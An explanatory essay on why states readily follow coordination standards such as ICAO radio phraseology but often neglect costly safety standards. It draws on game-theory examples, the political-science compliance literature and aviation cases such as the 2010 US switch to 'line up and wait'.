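# Why states follow coordination standards and often neglect costly safety standards, and which pattern an AI safety standard would fit

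## Two kinds of international rule, and what it means to comply

International standards are rules that governments agree to apply in fields such as aviation, radio, health and shipping. Governments follow some of these rules every day with hardly any policing, and neglect others for years after accepting them. Much of the difference comes from what a state gains or loses by following a particular rule. This matters for artificial intelligence because governments and companies are discussing common safety standards without knowing whether states would keep to them.

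When a Brazilian air traffic controller clears a Korean crew to climb, she says "climb to flight level three four zero", and the pilot repeats the instruction so she can check that he heard it correctly. Neither speaks the other's first language, but they understand each other because both trained on standard phrases published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). SKYbrary's *Standard Phraseology* (2026), an entry in an online reference work on aviation safety, explains that these phrases let people communicate quickly despite differences in language, and that repeating instructions exposes errors immediately. A pilot who used his own wording would endanger his own aircraft and gain nothing.

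When a health ministry learns of an outbreak that could spread abroad, such as one causing unexplained deaths in a port city, the International Health Regulations require it to notify the World Health Organization (WHO). The regulations are legally binding on nearly all states. Notification lets neighbouring countries screen travellers and prepare their hospitals. But the reporting country may lose tourists and export orders, even if the outbreak dies out by itself and the warning proves unnecessary.

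The controller's phrase comes from a coordination standard, a rule that each state wants to follow once enough others do, because its value comes from everyone doing the same thing. The ministry's duty comes from a costly safety standard, a rule whose cost falls on the complying state while much of the benefit goes to others. In *International "Standards" and International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) explain this distinction in terms of externalities, the effects that one party's conduct has on others. With a network externality, such as that of telephones, each new user makes the system more valuable to the rest, and the main difficulty is agreeing on one version. With an ordinary externality, such as pollution, whoever causes the harm does not bear all of it and so has a reason to continue. Game theorists call this situation a Prisoner's Dilemma.

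Most of the historical evidence on the two kinds of rule comes from four organisations. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, has 193 member states. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) coordinates the use of radio frequencies. It grew out of the International Telegraphic Union of 1865, which Thompson and Snidal place among the early international bodies concerned mainly with technical matters and standards. WHO administers the health regulations. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) writes safety and pollution rules for shipping, which must be applied by a ship's flag state, the state where it is registered.

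The two kinds of rule differ in the incentives they give states, and a single document can contain both. Rules on outbreak reporting, for example, can set a common format, which benefits every ministry, and require states to send reports, which is costly for the sender. Incentives also change over time. In November 2007 ICAO changed the phrases and procedures for published departure and arrival routes, which often have altitude limits at particular points. The change affected how pilots should respond when a controller tells them to climb or descend along such a route. IATA's *Phraseology Conflict SID/STAR* (2015), a report by the airlines' trade association based on 1,082 survey responses, most of them from pilots, found that states had implemented the change inconsistently, and that pilots and controllers had begun to rely on assumptions about what the other meant. A state that switches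 before the others pays for retraining but gets little of the benefit until they follow, so a coordination standard under revision can temporarily look like a costly one.

### Four things called compliance

People use the word compliance for at least four different things, as the standard phrases for aviation radio show. First, a state accepts the standard. Second, it writes the standard into national law or official guidance, and the text can change at this stage. Said (2011), in *Phraseology Report*, a study for IATA, notes that many national authorities publish their own radio manuals, which expand on ICAO's provisions and sometimes modify them to suit local conditions. Third, controllers and pilots use the standard phrases. Fourth, the phrases prevent misunderstandings.

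Political scientists generally say that a state complies with a rule when its actual behaviour conforms to what the rule prescribes. Simmons (1998) uses this definition, which comes from the political scientist Oran Young, in *Compliance with International Agreements*, a review of the research. Compliance is distinct from implementation, which is writing the rule into national law, and from effectiveness, which is the rule's effect on the problem itself. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, prefers a more modest test of effectiveness, whether the rule led to observable, desired changes in behaviour, because so many other things influence whether a problem such as pollution goes away. By this test, a rule can be effective and still leave the problem unsolved.

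Some states accept human rights treaties without doing what the treaties require. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states generally tend to keep their agreements, but they grant that some governments joined the major human rights conventions without any serious intention of abiding by them. Passing national laws does not guarantee compliance either. The states able to supply nuclear technology agreed not to export sensitive items to states without nuclear weapons, and adopted export controls to carry out the agreement. Inspectors in Iraq nevertheless found that its weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where one would expect such controls to work best.

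A state can also comply without doing anything. Raustiala writes that for most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. Recorded compliance was nearly perfect, but Chayes and Chayes point out that the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Even that record was doubtful. Raustiala mentions later evidence that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its catch data and may have exceeded its quotas by a wide margin. After the Soviet economy collapsed, the successor states met the terms of many environmental treaties simply because their factories were producing less. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* gives a similar example. The Kyoto Protocol measured cuts in greenhouse gases against 1990 levels, so Russia had already made huge reductions before it took any step under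 the agreement.

A law can also change behavior when people don't comply with it. Los Angeles spent decades failing to meet the limits of the US Clean Air Act. In the late 1980s it could exceed the ozone limit on 180 days a year, and the estimate for 1999 was under 60. Raustiala takes this as a sign that the law had some effect, though other causes may have contributed. His other example is the speed limit, which most drivers break but which still seems to hold speeds down. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, the share of motorists going faster than 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 percent in the first months, and out-of-state drivers made up most of the increase.

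High compliance is especially hard to interpret between states, because states have to consent to the rules that bind them. A national majority can impose a speed limit on people who dislike it, but governments negotiating a treaty can agree to require only what they all already do. If a treaty is demanding, a government can wait to accept it until it is ready. Raustiala's example is the International Monetary Fund's currency rules, which members choose when to accept. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply well and that enforcement has had little to do with it. But they dispute what other scholars infer from that record, because if the rules require little change, good compliance doesn't show that states would keep to harder ones without enforcement.

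Once most others have adopted a coordination standard, a state would follow it for its own convenience, so near-total compliance does not prove that states are willing to make sacrifices. A comparison between the two kinds of rule therefore has to take account of depth, which is how far a rule requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Putnam (2019) argues that researchers who have concluded that compliance is not worth measuring at all have over-corrected, making it harder to observe how law affects behaviour. Her point seems right as long as the measure of behaviour stays separate from the other three.

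### The lack of a common scale

Even so, behaviour is difficult to measure. A compliance rate needs a denominator, and Simmons notes that it is far from clear what that would be for standing treaty rules. Chayes and Chayes give the example of Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey and Jordan. Nobody has a sensible way to weigh the borders it respected against those it violated. They conclude that the general claims that states usually keep their agreements and that states break them whenever it suits them are both assumptions researchers bring to the evidence, and that neither can be proved empirically.

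Compliance is easier to compare within a single field than across fields, which do not share a scale. Dai, who studies how treaty organisations collect information about compliance, finds that they differ tremendously. ICAO audits its members and publishes a score for each state's "effective implementation", broken down by technical area. These scores mostly concern the state's work as a supervisor. ICAO explains that a "significant safety concern", its warning about a state with serious shortcomings, means that the state is not providing enough oversight, and does not necessarily indicate a deficiency in an airline, airport or air traffic service. In health, states assess themselves. WHO's *IHR States Parties Self-Assessment Annual Reporting* sets out every party's duty to report each year on its core public health capacities. A country could score well on laboratories and surveillance and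 still not report an outbreak.

No well-known scores like those from aviation audits measure whether pilots and controllers use standard phrases, or whether radio operators stay on their assigned frequencies. For phraseology, the closest measure is Said's survey, which IATA ran with the international federations of pilots and controllers. 2,070 pilots and 568 controllers answered it. Of the pilots, 44 percent said they encountered non-standard phraseology at least once per flight, 38 percent once in ten flights and 12 percent once in a hundred, while 6 percent said they had never encountered it.

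The survey also asked pilots how often they reported such events through their companies' reporting systems. One percent reported every event, 57 percent reported those that had safety consequences, and 42 percent never reported any. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that people are speaking as the standard requires. Said suggests that the events may be so common that pilots see no value in reporting each one.

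These figures record the perceptions of pilots who volunteered to respond, and fewer answered in regions where English is not the main language. Of the pilots who named a region where they most often heard non-standard phrases, 27 percent chose North America and 22 percent Europe, but the choice depends partly on where a pilot flies. Overall compliance could still be high, because a flight involves many radio exchanges and one non-standard phrase is enough for a pilot to answer "once per flight". Researchers have also studied individual countries, including Indonesia (Gharibnavaz and Agustina 2026, *Common Deviations from Standard Phraseology among Indonesian Pilots and Air Traffic Controllers*), but together these studies do not provide a score comparable to an ICAO audit.

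The belief that coordination standards win more compliance than costly ones therefore rests partly on reasoning about incentives and partly on a lack of complaints. The evidence is probably also skewed, because organisations send auditors where they expect states to fall short, and so find failures of supervision more readily than careless speech on a radio channel. The difference in compliance may well be real, but nobody can measure it reliably.

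### Unwilling or unable

A state may fail to comply because it does not want to or because it cannot. Chayes and Chayes think that deliberate violation is rare, and trace most failures to ambiguous treaty language, limited capacity, and the time that large social or economic changes take. They base the claim that it is rare on general familiarity with foreign affairs, since they argue that no overall count is possible.

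A government's capacity to comply matters more for some rules than for others. Even the poorest government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But a government that has promised to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent has to change what power companies and drivers do, which takes scientists, inspectors, money and a working bureaucracy. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, required its members to report their consumption of those chemicals every year. Four years after it was signed, only about half had fully done so. A group of experts found that the great majority of non-reporting states were developing countries, and that most of these could not comply without technical assistance.

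The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia is a case of the other sort, a breach that training and equipment would not have prevented. A 1972 treaty with the United States on missile defence allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of the national territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union built this one about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, pointing across Siberia. For years it claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, but it eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

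The OECD, writing about how businesses and citizens respond to domestic regulation, adds a third possibility, that people do not know or understand the rule. This best fits pilots and controllers after ICAO's 2007 revision. They were presumably willing and able to use the agreed phrases, but some were unsure what the phrases now meant.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether a state is unable or unwilling to comply, because capacity is partly a matter of choice. Chayes and Chayes observe that when states fail to file the reports a treaty requires, the usual explanation is either a weak bureaucracy or a low priority at home. A government that gives its inspectors no budget can blame a weak bureaucracy when the real reason is low priority. The distinction still matters because money and training can help a health ministry that has no laboratory to identify a virus, but they will not persuade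 a ministry to report a virus it has already identified if it is waiting for the tourist season to end.

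## Why one kind of rule enforces itself and the other invites free riding

A health ministry that does not report a virus it knows about is responding to its payoffs, which are what it expects to gain or lose from each choice given what other governments do. In the early 1980s political scientists began to sort international rules by their payoffs, using ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on the choices of others.

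Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, described two dilemmas that lead self-interested states to make joint decisions. In a dilemma of common interests, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the states prefer a certain outcome, but each one's own calculation leads it to a choice that prevents that outcome. Solving this requires what Stein calls collaboration, with formal machinery to detect cheating and secure compliance. In a dilemma of common aversions, the states all want to avoid some outcome, such as two aircraft meeting on the same route, but may disagree about which of several safe arrangements to adopt. They need only coordination, which is self-enforcing, so a convention is enough.

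Stein calls a rule self-enforcing only if a state that breaks it suffers immediately from its own act, as when a pilot's odd wording confuses the controller guiding him. The economist Lester Telser had also applied the word to agreements that the parties keep because they fear what the others will do later. Stein's sense is more useful for comparing standards, because a rule that relies on retaliation works only if somebody notices the breach and somebody is willing to respond.

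In *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, Snidal (1985) criticized scholars for treating the Prisoner's Dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. He built a separate model of coordination that allowed more than the usual two players and two choices each, and showed that some cooperation problems have very different properties from the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In 2001, Abbott and Snidal published a typology of standards based on two distinctions. The first separates network benefits from harms imposed on others, and the second separates physical or technical effects from the effects of government policy. Standard phrases for aviation radio produce a technical network benefit, while oil discharged at sea is a physical harm. A policy can become more useful as others adopt it, as when countries accept each other's test certificates, or it can do harm, as when a lax ship registry draws owners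 away from stricter ones. Abbott and Snidal conclude that these four situations usually call for different mixtures of private and public bodies, working at national, regional or global level.

### A shared format among ten states

To see how the two kinds of rule differ, suppose ten states exchange accident data, each using either format A or format B. A state gains 1 for every other state that uses the same format and loses 3 if it changes formats.

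If k of the other nine states use A, a state that uses B gets 9 − k by keeping B and k − 3 by switching. Switching is better when k − 3 is greater than 9 − k, so the state switches once at least seven of the other nine use A. If only six do, it gets 3 either way and has no reason to move.

This number is the tipping threshold, the number of adopters beyond which the remaining states gain by adopting too. Once seven states use A, the eighth gains 2 by joining them, the ninth gains 4 and the tenth gains 6. When all ten use A, a state that left would lose the whole benefit of 9 and pay 3 to switch, so nobody has to inspect or threaten it to keep it using A.

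By the same arithmetic, states can get stuck. If five use A and five use B, each has four partners and gets 4. A state that switched alone would have five partners but lose 3 by switching, leaving it with 2, so no state switches. Yet if everyone used one format, the states that had switched would get 6 and the others 9. If two states on B switched together, each would at first get 3 instead of 4, but A would then have seven users, and the three states still on B would gain by following. A conference or treaty can start the change by letting states promise to switch at the same time.

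### A costly precaution among ten states

Now suppose each of the ten states can take a precaution against accidents whose effects cross borders. A state that takes it gives up 6 and provides a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, including itself. If all ten take it, each receives 10 and gives up 6, for a net gain of 4. If one state skips it while the other nine comply, that state receives 9 and gives up nothing. If none take it, every state gets 0.

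The table compares the two cases. Each row gives the number of other states, out of nine, that use format A or take the precaution.

| Others following the rule | Format: keep B | Format: switch to A | Precaution: skip it | Precaution: take it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | −3 | 0 | −5 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| 9 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 4 |

A state's better choice of format depends on how many others have adopted A, but skipping the precaution leaves a state 5 better off however many others comply, because it saves 6 and loses only its own 1. The remaining states therefore never reach a point where they gain by joining. Each precaution produces benefits of 10 at a cost of 6, so the group would be better off if every state took it, but nine of those ten units go to other states.

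This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each party does better by not complying, whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if all complied. Oye sets out the order of preferences that defines it in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy*. Each party most prefers to cheat while the others comply (worth 9 in the example), then for everyone to comply (4), then for everyone to cheat (0), and least prefers to comply alone (−5). The state that gets 9 is free riding, because it benefits from the others' compliance but avoids the cost of complying itself.

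Real states differ more than these ten do. A country with a long coastline or a large airline might gain 7 from its own precaution and take it whatever the others did. Stein points out that when some states always do better by cheating and others would cooperate if their partners did, an agreement has to restrain the first group and assure the second that the first is restrained.

The problem changes if the precaution works only when all ten states take it, as with a quarantine that fails at its weakest border. If it still costs each state 6 and full compliance gives each 10, every state still gains 4 when all comply. But a state that skips now gets nothing, because its gap ruins the protection for everyone, including itself. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to comply if the others do, but not if it expects them to defect. Oye illustrates it with the usual story of hunters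 who have surrounded a stag. They will all eat well if they stay at their posts, but a hunter who suspects that another will run after a rabbit does better to chase one himself.

In an assurance game, cooperation can fail because states doubt that others will comply. A state in the quarantine example should pay its 6 only if it thinks there is at least a 60 percent chance that all nine others will comply. If it treats their decisions as independent, each must be about 94 percent likely to comply, because the probabilities multiply. Stein mentions extradition treaties as agreements that mainly assure states that others will comply. A monitoring body that publishes which states are complying could be enough to make such a rule work, even without the power to punish. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each state would only learn from the same information that it could safely free ride, unless the states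 also meant to respond to violations.

### What repeated dealings can sustain

Governments may well intend to respond to violations, because they deal with the same partners year after year. Cooperation theorists argued in the 1980s that the prospect of a response can sustain compliance even in a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) illustrates this idea with reconnaissance satellites. Each side leaves the other's satellites alone because it expects to lose its own if it attacks.

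How well this works depends on the discount factor, the weight a state gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. A state with a discount factor of 0.9 values a payoff of 10 in the next round as much as 9 now. A government that expects to lose office soon, or doubts the arrangement will last, has a lower discount factor.

The ten states could announce that if anyone skips the precaution, they will all stop taking it for good, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. If d is the discount factor, a state that always complies would get 4 now, 4d in the next round, 4d² in the one after, and so on, for a total of 4/(1 − d). A state that cheats would get 9 once and 0 ever after. Complying is at least as good as cheating when 4/(1 − d) is at least 9, which requires a discount factor of at least 5/9, or about 0.56.

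If cheating stays hidden for three rounds, the cheat collects 9 + 9d + 9d² before anyone reacts, which equals 9(1 − d³)/(1 − d). Complying is then at least as good only if 4 ≥ 9(1 − d³). This requires d³ ≥ 5/9, or a discount factor of at least about 0.82. If cheating stays hidden for ten rounds, the discount factor must be at least about 0.94.

Slow detection weakens the threat of punishment because a cheating state enjoys its gain for longer, and because the penalty comes later and so counts for less. The same government may therefore comply with a rule whose breaches everyone sees immediately and cheat on one whose breaches take years to surface, even if the penalty is the same. For example, a radio operator notices quickly when a foreign transmitter strays onto its frequency, but a state that neglects to inspect its ships may go unnoticed until one of them sinks.

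Fearon derives a general version of this condition for two states. He finds that an agreement can hold if the discount rate multiplied by the time needed to detect cheating stays below a limit. The discount rate is higher when a state cares less about the future. The limit is higher when a lack of cooperation does more harm, and lower when cheating brings larger gains. With the payoffs of the ten-state example, the limit is the natural logarithm of 9/5, about 0.59. A government that discounted the future at 5 percent a year would then comply even if detecting a breach took eleven years. One that discounted it at 30 percent would comply only if a breach were detected within about two years.

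These calculations depend on the other states carrying out their threat. In the ten-state example they would have good reason not to, because after one state cheats, the other nine still get 3 each if they keep taking the precaution and 0 if they all stop. Downs and colleagues quote the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, who makes much the same point about real treaties: responding to a violation by violating the treaty hurts the members who complied as well as the one who did not.

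The compliers would still gain as long as seven of them remained, since each would receive 7 and give up 6. Three states might therefore free ride while the rest tolerated it. If one of the seven then left, the remaining six would only break even. They would lose nothing by stopping, so their threat to stop would become believable. Repeated dealings can sustain some compliance in this way, but full compliance is harder to reach than the figure of 5/9 suggests.

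Stein doubts that states often meet the conditions for cooperating without an agreement. He argues that the game must repeat indefinitely, while states know they can disappear, and that the stakes are typically so high that fear of exploitation drives states to defect. His argument fits arms races better than ship inspection or outbreak reporting, where a year of being exploited costs money but does not endanger the state.

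Penalties can also be too short to deter cheating. In the ten-state example, a state that cheats gains 5 in that round and loses 4 in each later round of suspended cooperation. One round of suspension is therefore never enough to deter it, but two rounds are enough if the discount factor is at least about 0.72.

Downs and colleagues made a similar calculation for a tariff treaty between two states, each with a starting tariff of 100 percent and a discount factor of 0.95. In their model, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if a violation leads to two periods of retaliation. Larger cuts need longer retaliation, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

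### High compliance and easy treaties

Real governments seldom impose such penalties, yet their record of compliance is generally good. Chayes and Chayes think penalties are mostly irrelevant. They describe military and economic sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, and look for other reasons why states comply.

Chayes and Chayes argue that once a government has adopted a rule, its officials routinely follow it, because recalculating the costs and benefits each time would take up staff who have more urgent work. An official who proposes to break a treaty outright has to persuade colleagues who assume that the government will keep it. Chayes and Chayes also argue that negotiation fits a treaty to the interests of its members, and that governments feel bound by law.

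Chayes and Chayes illustrate the last point with the 1972 treaty on missile defence. Without it, the Soviet Union could lawfully have built a defensive system, and the United States would have responded with some limited military or political move. Building the same system in breach of the treaty would have provoked a broadly hostile reaction and endangered cooperation for a long time. If they are right, accepting a rule makes the consequences of breaking it worse, even when the rule contains no penalty.

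They also cite a survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations, in which the political scientist Robert Keohane found only forty theoretically interesting cases where a commitment had become inconvenient and there was a serious question of whether to comply. The survey covers only one country, and the number would also be small if the United States had mostly promised things it found convenient.

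On this account, states that fail to comply mainly need help. Chayes and Chayes recommend technical and financial assistance, better ways to settle disputes about what a rule means, and more open reporting. In the ten-state example, financial help lowers a poor state's cost of 6. If the other nine covered slightly more than 5 of it, the poor state would gain by taking the precaution, and the nine would receive 9 between them. But free riding would still be a problem, since each of the nine would prefer the other eight to pay.

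Downs and colleagues use a story about school orchestras to show why a good compliance record proves little. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to the music budget have done any harm. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts, finds about the same number, and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But the orchestras with less rehearsal time may have chosen easier pieces. States choose their treaties too, and they are unlikely to spend years negotiating one that they expect members to break.

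Downs and colleagues draw their main evidence from U.S. arms control agreements since 1945. The first strategic arms agreement with the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. The second allowed the number of intercontinental missiles carrying several warheads to grow by 40 percent. Counting the cruise missiles it permitted on bombers, nuclear weapons could increase by 50 to 70 percent. Neither government needed much policing to comply with such terms. Downs and colleagues argue that the Montreal Protocol also needed little enforcement, because most of the cuts in emissions came before states ratified it.

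They find that when rules grew more demanding, enforcement grew stronger too. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main trade treaty after the Second World War, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. In the 1990s the members agreed to much lower trade barriers, created the World Trade Organization, and made retaliation automatic unless every member, including the one that had won the case, voted against it. In the same period the members of the European Community deepened their cooperation and gave its court more power to punish breaches.

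Downs and colleagues also describe violations that neither confusion nor poverty can explain. Under the Washington naval treaty signed after the First World War, Japan and Italy both built cruisers about 20 percent larger than they announced. In eleven international fisheries commissions with weak enforcement, the frequent violators included rich countries that could have monitored their own catches. Much as with the ten-state precaution, these countries saw little reason to restrain their fishermen when they expected others to ignore the rules.

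The weak point in their case is that nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, and Downs and colleagues call their own estimates of depth crude. The treaties signed at the end of the Cold War also look like counterexamples, since they removed whole classes of missiles from Europe and cut the warheads they covered by about 40 percent without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that those cuts looked deep because of how the Soviet system had behaved, and that system no longer exists. The reply is reasonable, but one could explain away almost any deep and unenforced treaty by pointing to some change in the parties, which makes their claim hard to refute.

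The Montreal Protocol became considerably stricter within three years. It began in 1987 with a planned 50 percent cut in the use of the main chemicals by 2000. Chayes and Chayes report that by June 1990 the members had agreed to phase them out completely by the same date. *Earth stewardship*, a more recent paper on environmental policy, partly credits the treaty's threat to restrict trade with countries that stayed outside. If that is right, the protocol was less shallow than Downs and colleagues thought, but it strengthens their more general claim that deep rules need penalties.

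Downs and colleagues seem to have the better argument about what the compliance record can show, because a high overall rate mixes easy rules with costly ones. They expect violations to be much more common in treaties with a Prisoner's Dilemma structure than in coordination treaties, unless states can detect and punish cheating. Chayes and Chayes come close to granting the point about selection. They write that governments accept looser terms when they doubt that others will comply, and that if members constantly violate a treaty, the original bargain probably did not suit their interests. Their advice about assistance still holds for governments that are willing but unable to comply.

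### Bargaining before enforcement

Both sides of that dispute concentrate on what happens after states have agreed. Fearon thinks that this focus, and the practice of classifying an issue as either a coordination problem or a Prisoner's Dilemma, leave out part of the problem governments face. States can nearly always write a treaty in many ways, and they disagree about which is best. They first have to bargain over the terms and then, in most cases, worry about whether everyone will keep to them.

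The ten-state example supports his point. If five states use format A and five use B, choosing A for everyone gives the A users 9 each and the B users 6, and choosing B does the reverse. Every state prefers either outcome to the 4 it gets now, but they disagree about which format to choose. States can bargain over the precaution too. If all ten take it, each gets 4. If three of them negotiate an exemption, those three get 7 each, and the seven that comply get 1. The seven are still better off than with no agreement, so the three have a reason to hold out for an exemption.

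In Fearon's model, two states choose between two possible agreements, each preferring a different one. Each holds out, hoping the other will concede, and both lose the benefits of cooperation until one does. They then enter a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which either can cheat.

Unless one side concedes immediately, the expected delay in this model is inversely proportional to the discount rate, so halving the rate doubles the wait. Patient governments find it easier to keep an agreement because they care about future retaliation. But they also hold out longer for better terms because they expect to live with them for a long time. Snidal had noticed a similar effect in coordination games, though he expected the stability of coordination to outweigh it. Fearon's result casts doubt on the common advice that international bodies promote cooperation simply by making it last, since governments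 also have more reason to fight over the terms of a permanent rule.

He adds that an even bargain is easier to enforce than a lopsided one, because the state with the worse terms has more reason to cheat. Governments that expect an agreement to be unenforceable have no reason to negotiate it seriously, or may sign it with no intention of keeping it. The serious negotiations available to study are therefore mostly ones where states thought enforcement was possible, which may make bargaining look like the main obstacle to cooperation in general. The orchestra example has the same selection problem, but here it arises earlier, when states decide whether to negotiate seriously.

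Fearon makes an exception for a very small number of agreements, such as air traffic control guidelines, which he says may largely enforce themselves. This exception preserves much of the two-way split between coordination standards and costly safety standards. The split still describes the incentives states face once they have settled the terms, but it cannot separate international problems with a conflict of interest from those without one, because both kinds of standard involve bargaining.

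If this is right, the two kinds of standard should cause trouble at different times. States should quarrel over a coordination standard when they choose it and again whenever they revise it. They had difficulty with ICAO's new climb instructions in 2007, for example, though they did not quite quarrel over them. Between revisions, they should need little policing. A state that fought for its own data format and lost will use the winning one anyway, because otherwise it has nobody to exchange data with. Negotiations over a costly safety standard may go smoothly, especially if the text is vague or governments do not expect anyone to check, and the trouble comes afterwards in how states behave. Even a state that got every exemption it wanted can save money by ignoring the rest of the treaty.

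## Why states follow aviation phraseology and spectrum rules, and when they do not

Radio offers two long-running tests of the idea that coordination standards need little policing once states have settled on them. Pilots and controllers use ICAO's standard phrases, and all countries share the available frequencies under the Radio Regulations, an ITU treaty that dates from 1906. Most of the time, states follow both sets of rules without being forced to. Both sometimes break down, and the breakdowns help explain what the incentive to comply depends on.

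### How a phrase becomes standard

The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, commits its members to make their aviation rules as uniform as practicable. Specialists draft a new phrase, ICAO asks the member states for comments, and the Council, a governing body of elected states, decides whether to approve it. In ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, a paper for its 2013 Assembly, the Council set out rules for this process, including that states should have enough time to prepare before a change takes effect and that no document should change more than once in a calendar year.

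ICAO's rules differ in legal weight. States undertake to conform to Standards, which ICAO considers necessary for the safety or regularity of international flights, and to try to conform to Recommended Practices, which it considers desirable. One Standard requires pilots and controllers to use ICAO's phrases wherever a suitable one exists, but most of the phrases appear in the Procedures for Air Navigation Services, which ICAO ranks below its Standards.

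Under Article 38 of the convention, a state that finds a Standard impracticable or thinks a different rule is necessary can depart from it without permission, as long as it notifies ICAO immediately. ICAO calls such a departure a "difference". When the Council amends a Standard, a state that will not change its own rules has sixty days to give notice. ICAO does not apply the notification duty to the Procedures, but states must publish significant differences from them in the national manual that airlines consult before flying to a country.

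A state can formally opt out of a standard phrase by sending a letter, but much of the resulting harm would fall on the state itself. If a country gave its controllers their own phrase for crossing a runway, foreign crews would hesitate, ask for a repeat while other pilots waited to speak, or occasionally get it wrong. Any resulting collision would happen on that country's own runway, perhaps with one of its own airliners. Its pilots, used to the home phrase, would also be more likely to misunderstand controllers abroad.

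States have neglected the rule that they report differences between their own rules and ICAO's standards. A country's own pilots already know its rules, so the reports mainly help foreign crews, while the country's aviation authority does the work. This makes reporting a small, burdensome rule inside a coordination system. In a 2013 paper, the Council called the state of reporting "far from satisfactory". Most of the states that failed to report had no effective procedure for identifying differences, and 52 percent of the states ICAO had audited had no formal training programme for the staff involved. The Council also recognised that aviation may be a low priority for governments struggling with health, education and poverty.

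ICAO had made the problem worse by publishing states' reported differences slowly. In some instances publication took an average of 22 months, and as long as 45, so states had little reason to hurry. Governments that do report their differences may still spend little on publishing them. According to Airservices Australia's *ICAO standards explanatory note*, the country publishes its differences only on a website, to save the industry money, because few people use them.

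Accident reports have a similar incentive problem. The state where an aircraft crashes has to investigate, and airlines everywhere can learn from its report. IATA (2026) calculates that states completed 63 percent of the reports they owed on accidents between 2019 and 2023. The rate was 81 percent in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and 19 percent in Africa, where a shortage of investigators is probably part of the explanation. The same convention covers phraseology, and its member governments seem to follow those rules more readily than its rules on sharing information.

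### From "position and hold" to "line up and wait"

Until 2010, American controllers told a pilot to "taxi into position and hold" when they wanted the aircraft to enter the runway and wait for permission to take off. ICAO's phrase was "line up and wait". The American wording sounded a lot like "taxi to holding point", which ICAO uses to mean stopping before the runway. An American pilot abroad who confused the two could taxi onto the runway in front of a landing aircraft.

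*Line Up and Wait Phraseology Change*, a notice from the pilots' association CalPilots, reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that differences between American and ICAO phrases added to the risk of runway incursions. In a runway incursion, an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. In July 2000 the board recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, adopt ICAO's phrases for movements on the ground. The FAA made this change on 30 September 2010.

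For ten years the United States kept a phrase that endangered its own flights, and the country's size probably explains much of the delay. In the ten-state example, all of a state's partners were foreign, but American controllers speak mostly to American pilots, who all knew the old phrase. If nine in ten conversations are between people who share a home phrase, switching risks temporary confusion in those nine to improve the tenth. The FAA convened a panel of experts to assess the dangers of changing the phrase.

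FAA's *Line Up and Wait (LUAW) Operations* (2010) lists the bodies that had asked for a change or recommended improvements to runway safety, and all of them were American. ICAO allows a controller, under certain conditions, to tell a pilot to line up behind a landing aircraft that both can see. The FAA adopted the phrase "line up and wait" but kept some of its own practice, telling its controllers not to attach such conditions.

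The United States had made a similar move in the mid-1990s, when it replaced its own weather report abbreviations with the international format. The old abbreviations had been in use since at least the 1960s, according to Flying's *Assuming the Position*. A large country can keep its own version of a coordination standard for decades, but it has a reason to switch as its pilots and airports deal with more foreigners.

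People do not always use the phrases their state has adopted. Pilots in Said's survey named North America more often than any other region for non-standard phrases. A pilot who shortens a phrase saves a second or two and usually comes to no harm. Native English speakers can also improvise more easily, and may not notice that a foreign colleague no longer understands them. A pilot therefore has less incentive to use the standard phrase in a single transmission than a state has to teach it, because a mistake in what the state teaches would be repeated thousands of times a day.

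### The English-language requirement

Standard phrases cover routine situations, but a pilot with a sick passenger or a failing engine may need ordinary language. Several fatal accidents convinced ICAO that some crews and controllers did not speak English well enough. In 2003 it gave pilots on international routes, and the controllers who handle them, until 5 March 2008 to prove their ability in the language they use on the radio, which is usually English. The minimum is level four on ICAO's six-level scale, and people at that level must retake the test every three years.

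A controller can learn a new phrase in a briefing, but bringing a workforce up to level four English can take months of classes, along with examiners and replacements for staff who are in class. A British or American airline pays almost nothing for this, while a country where few people learn English at school may have to teach most of its controllers. Every crew in that country's airspace benefits from the training, including foreign crews.

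Choosing English as a common language is a coordination problem, but paying to train pilots and controllers to a certain level of English is closer to the costly precaution in the ten-state example. The main difference is that the training also protects the country's own passengers, so the country keeps a larger share of the benefit.

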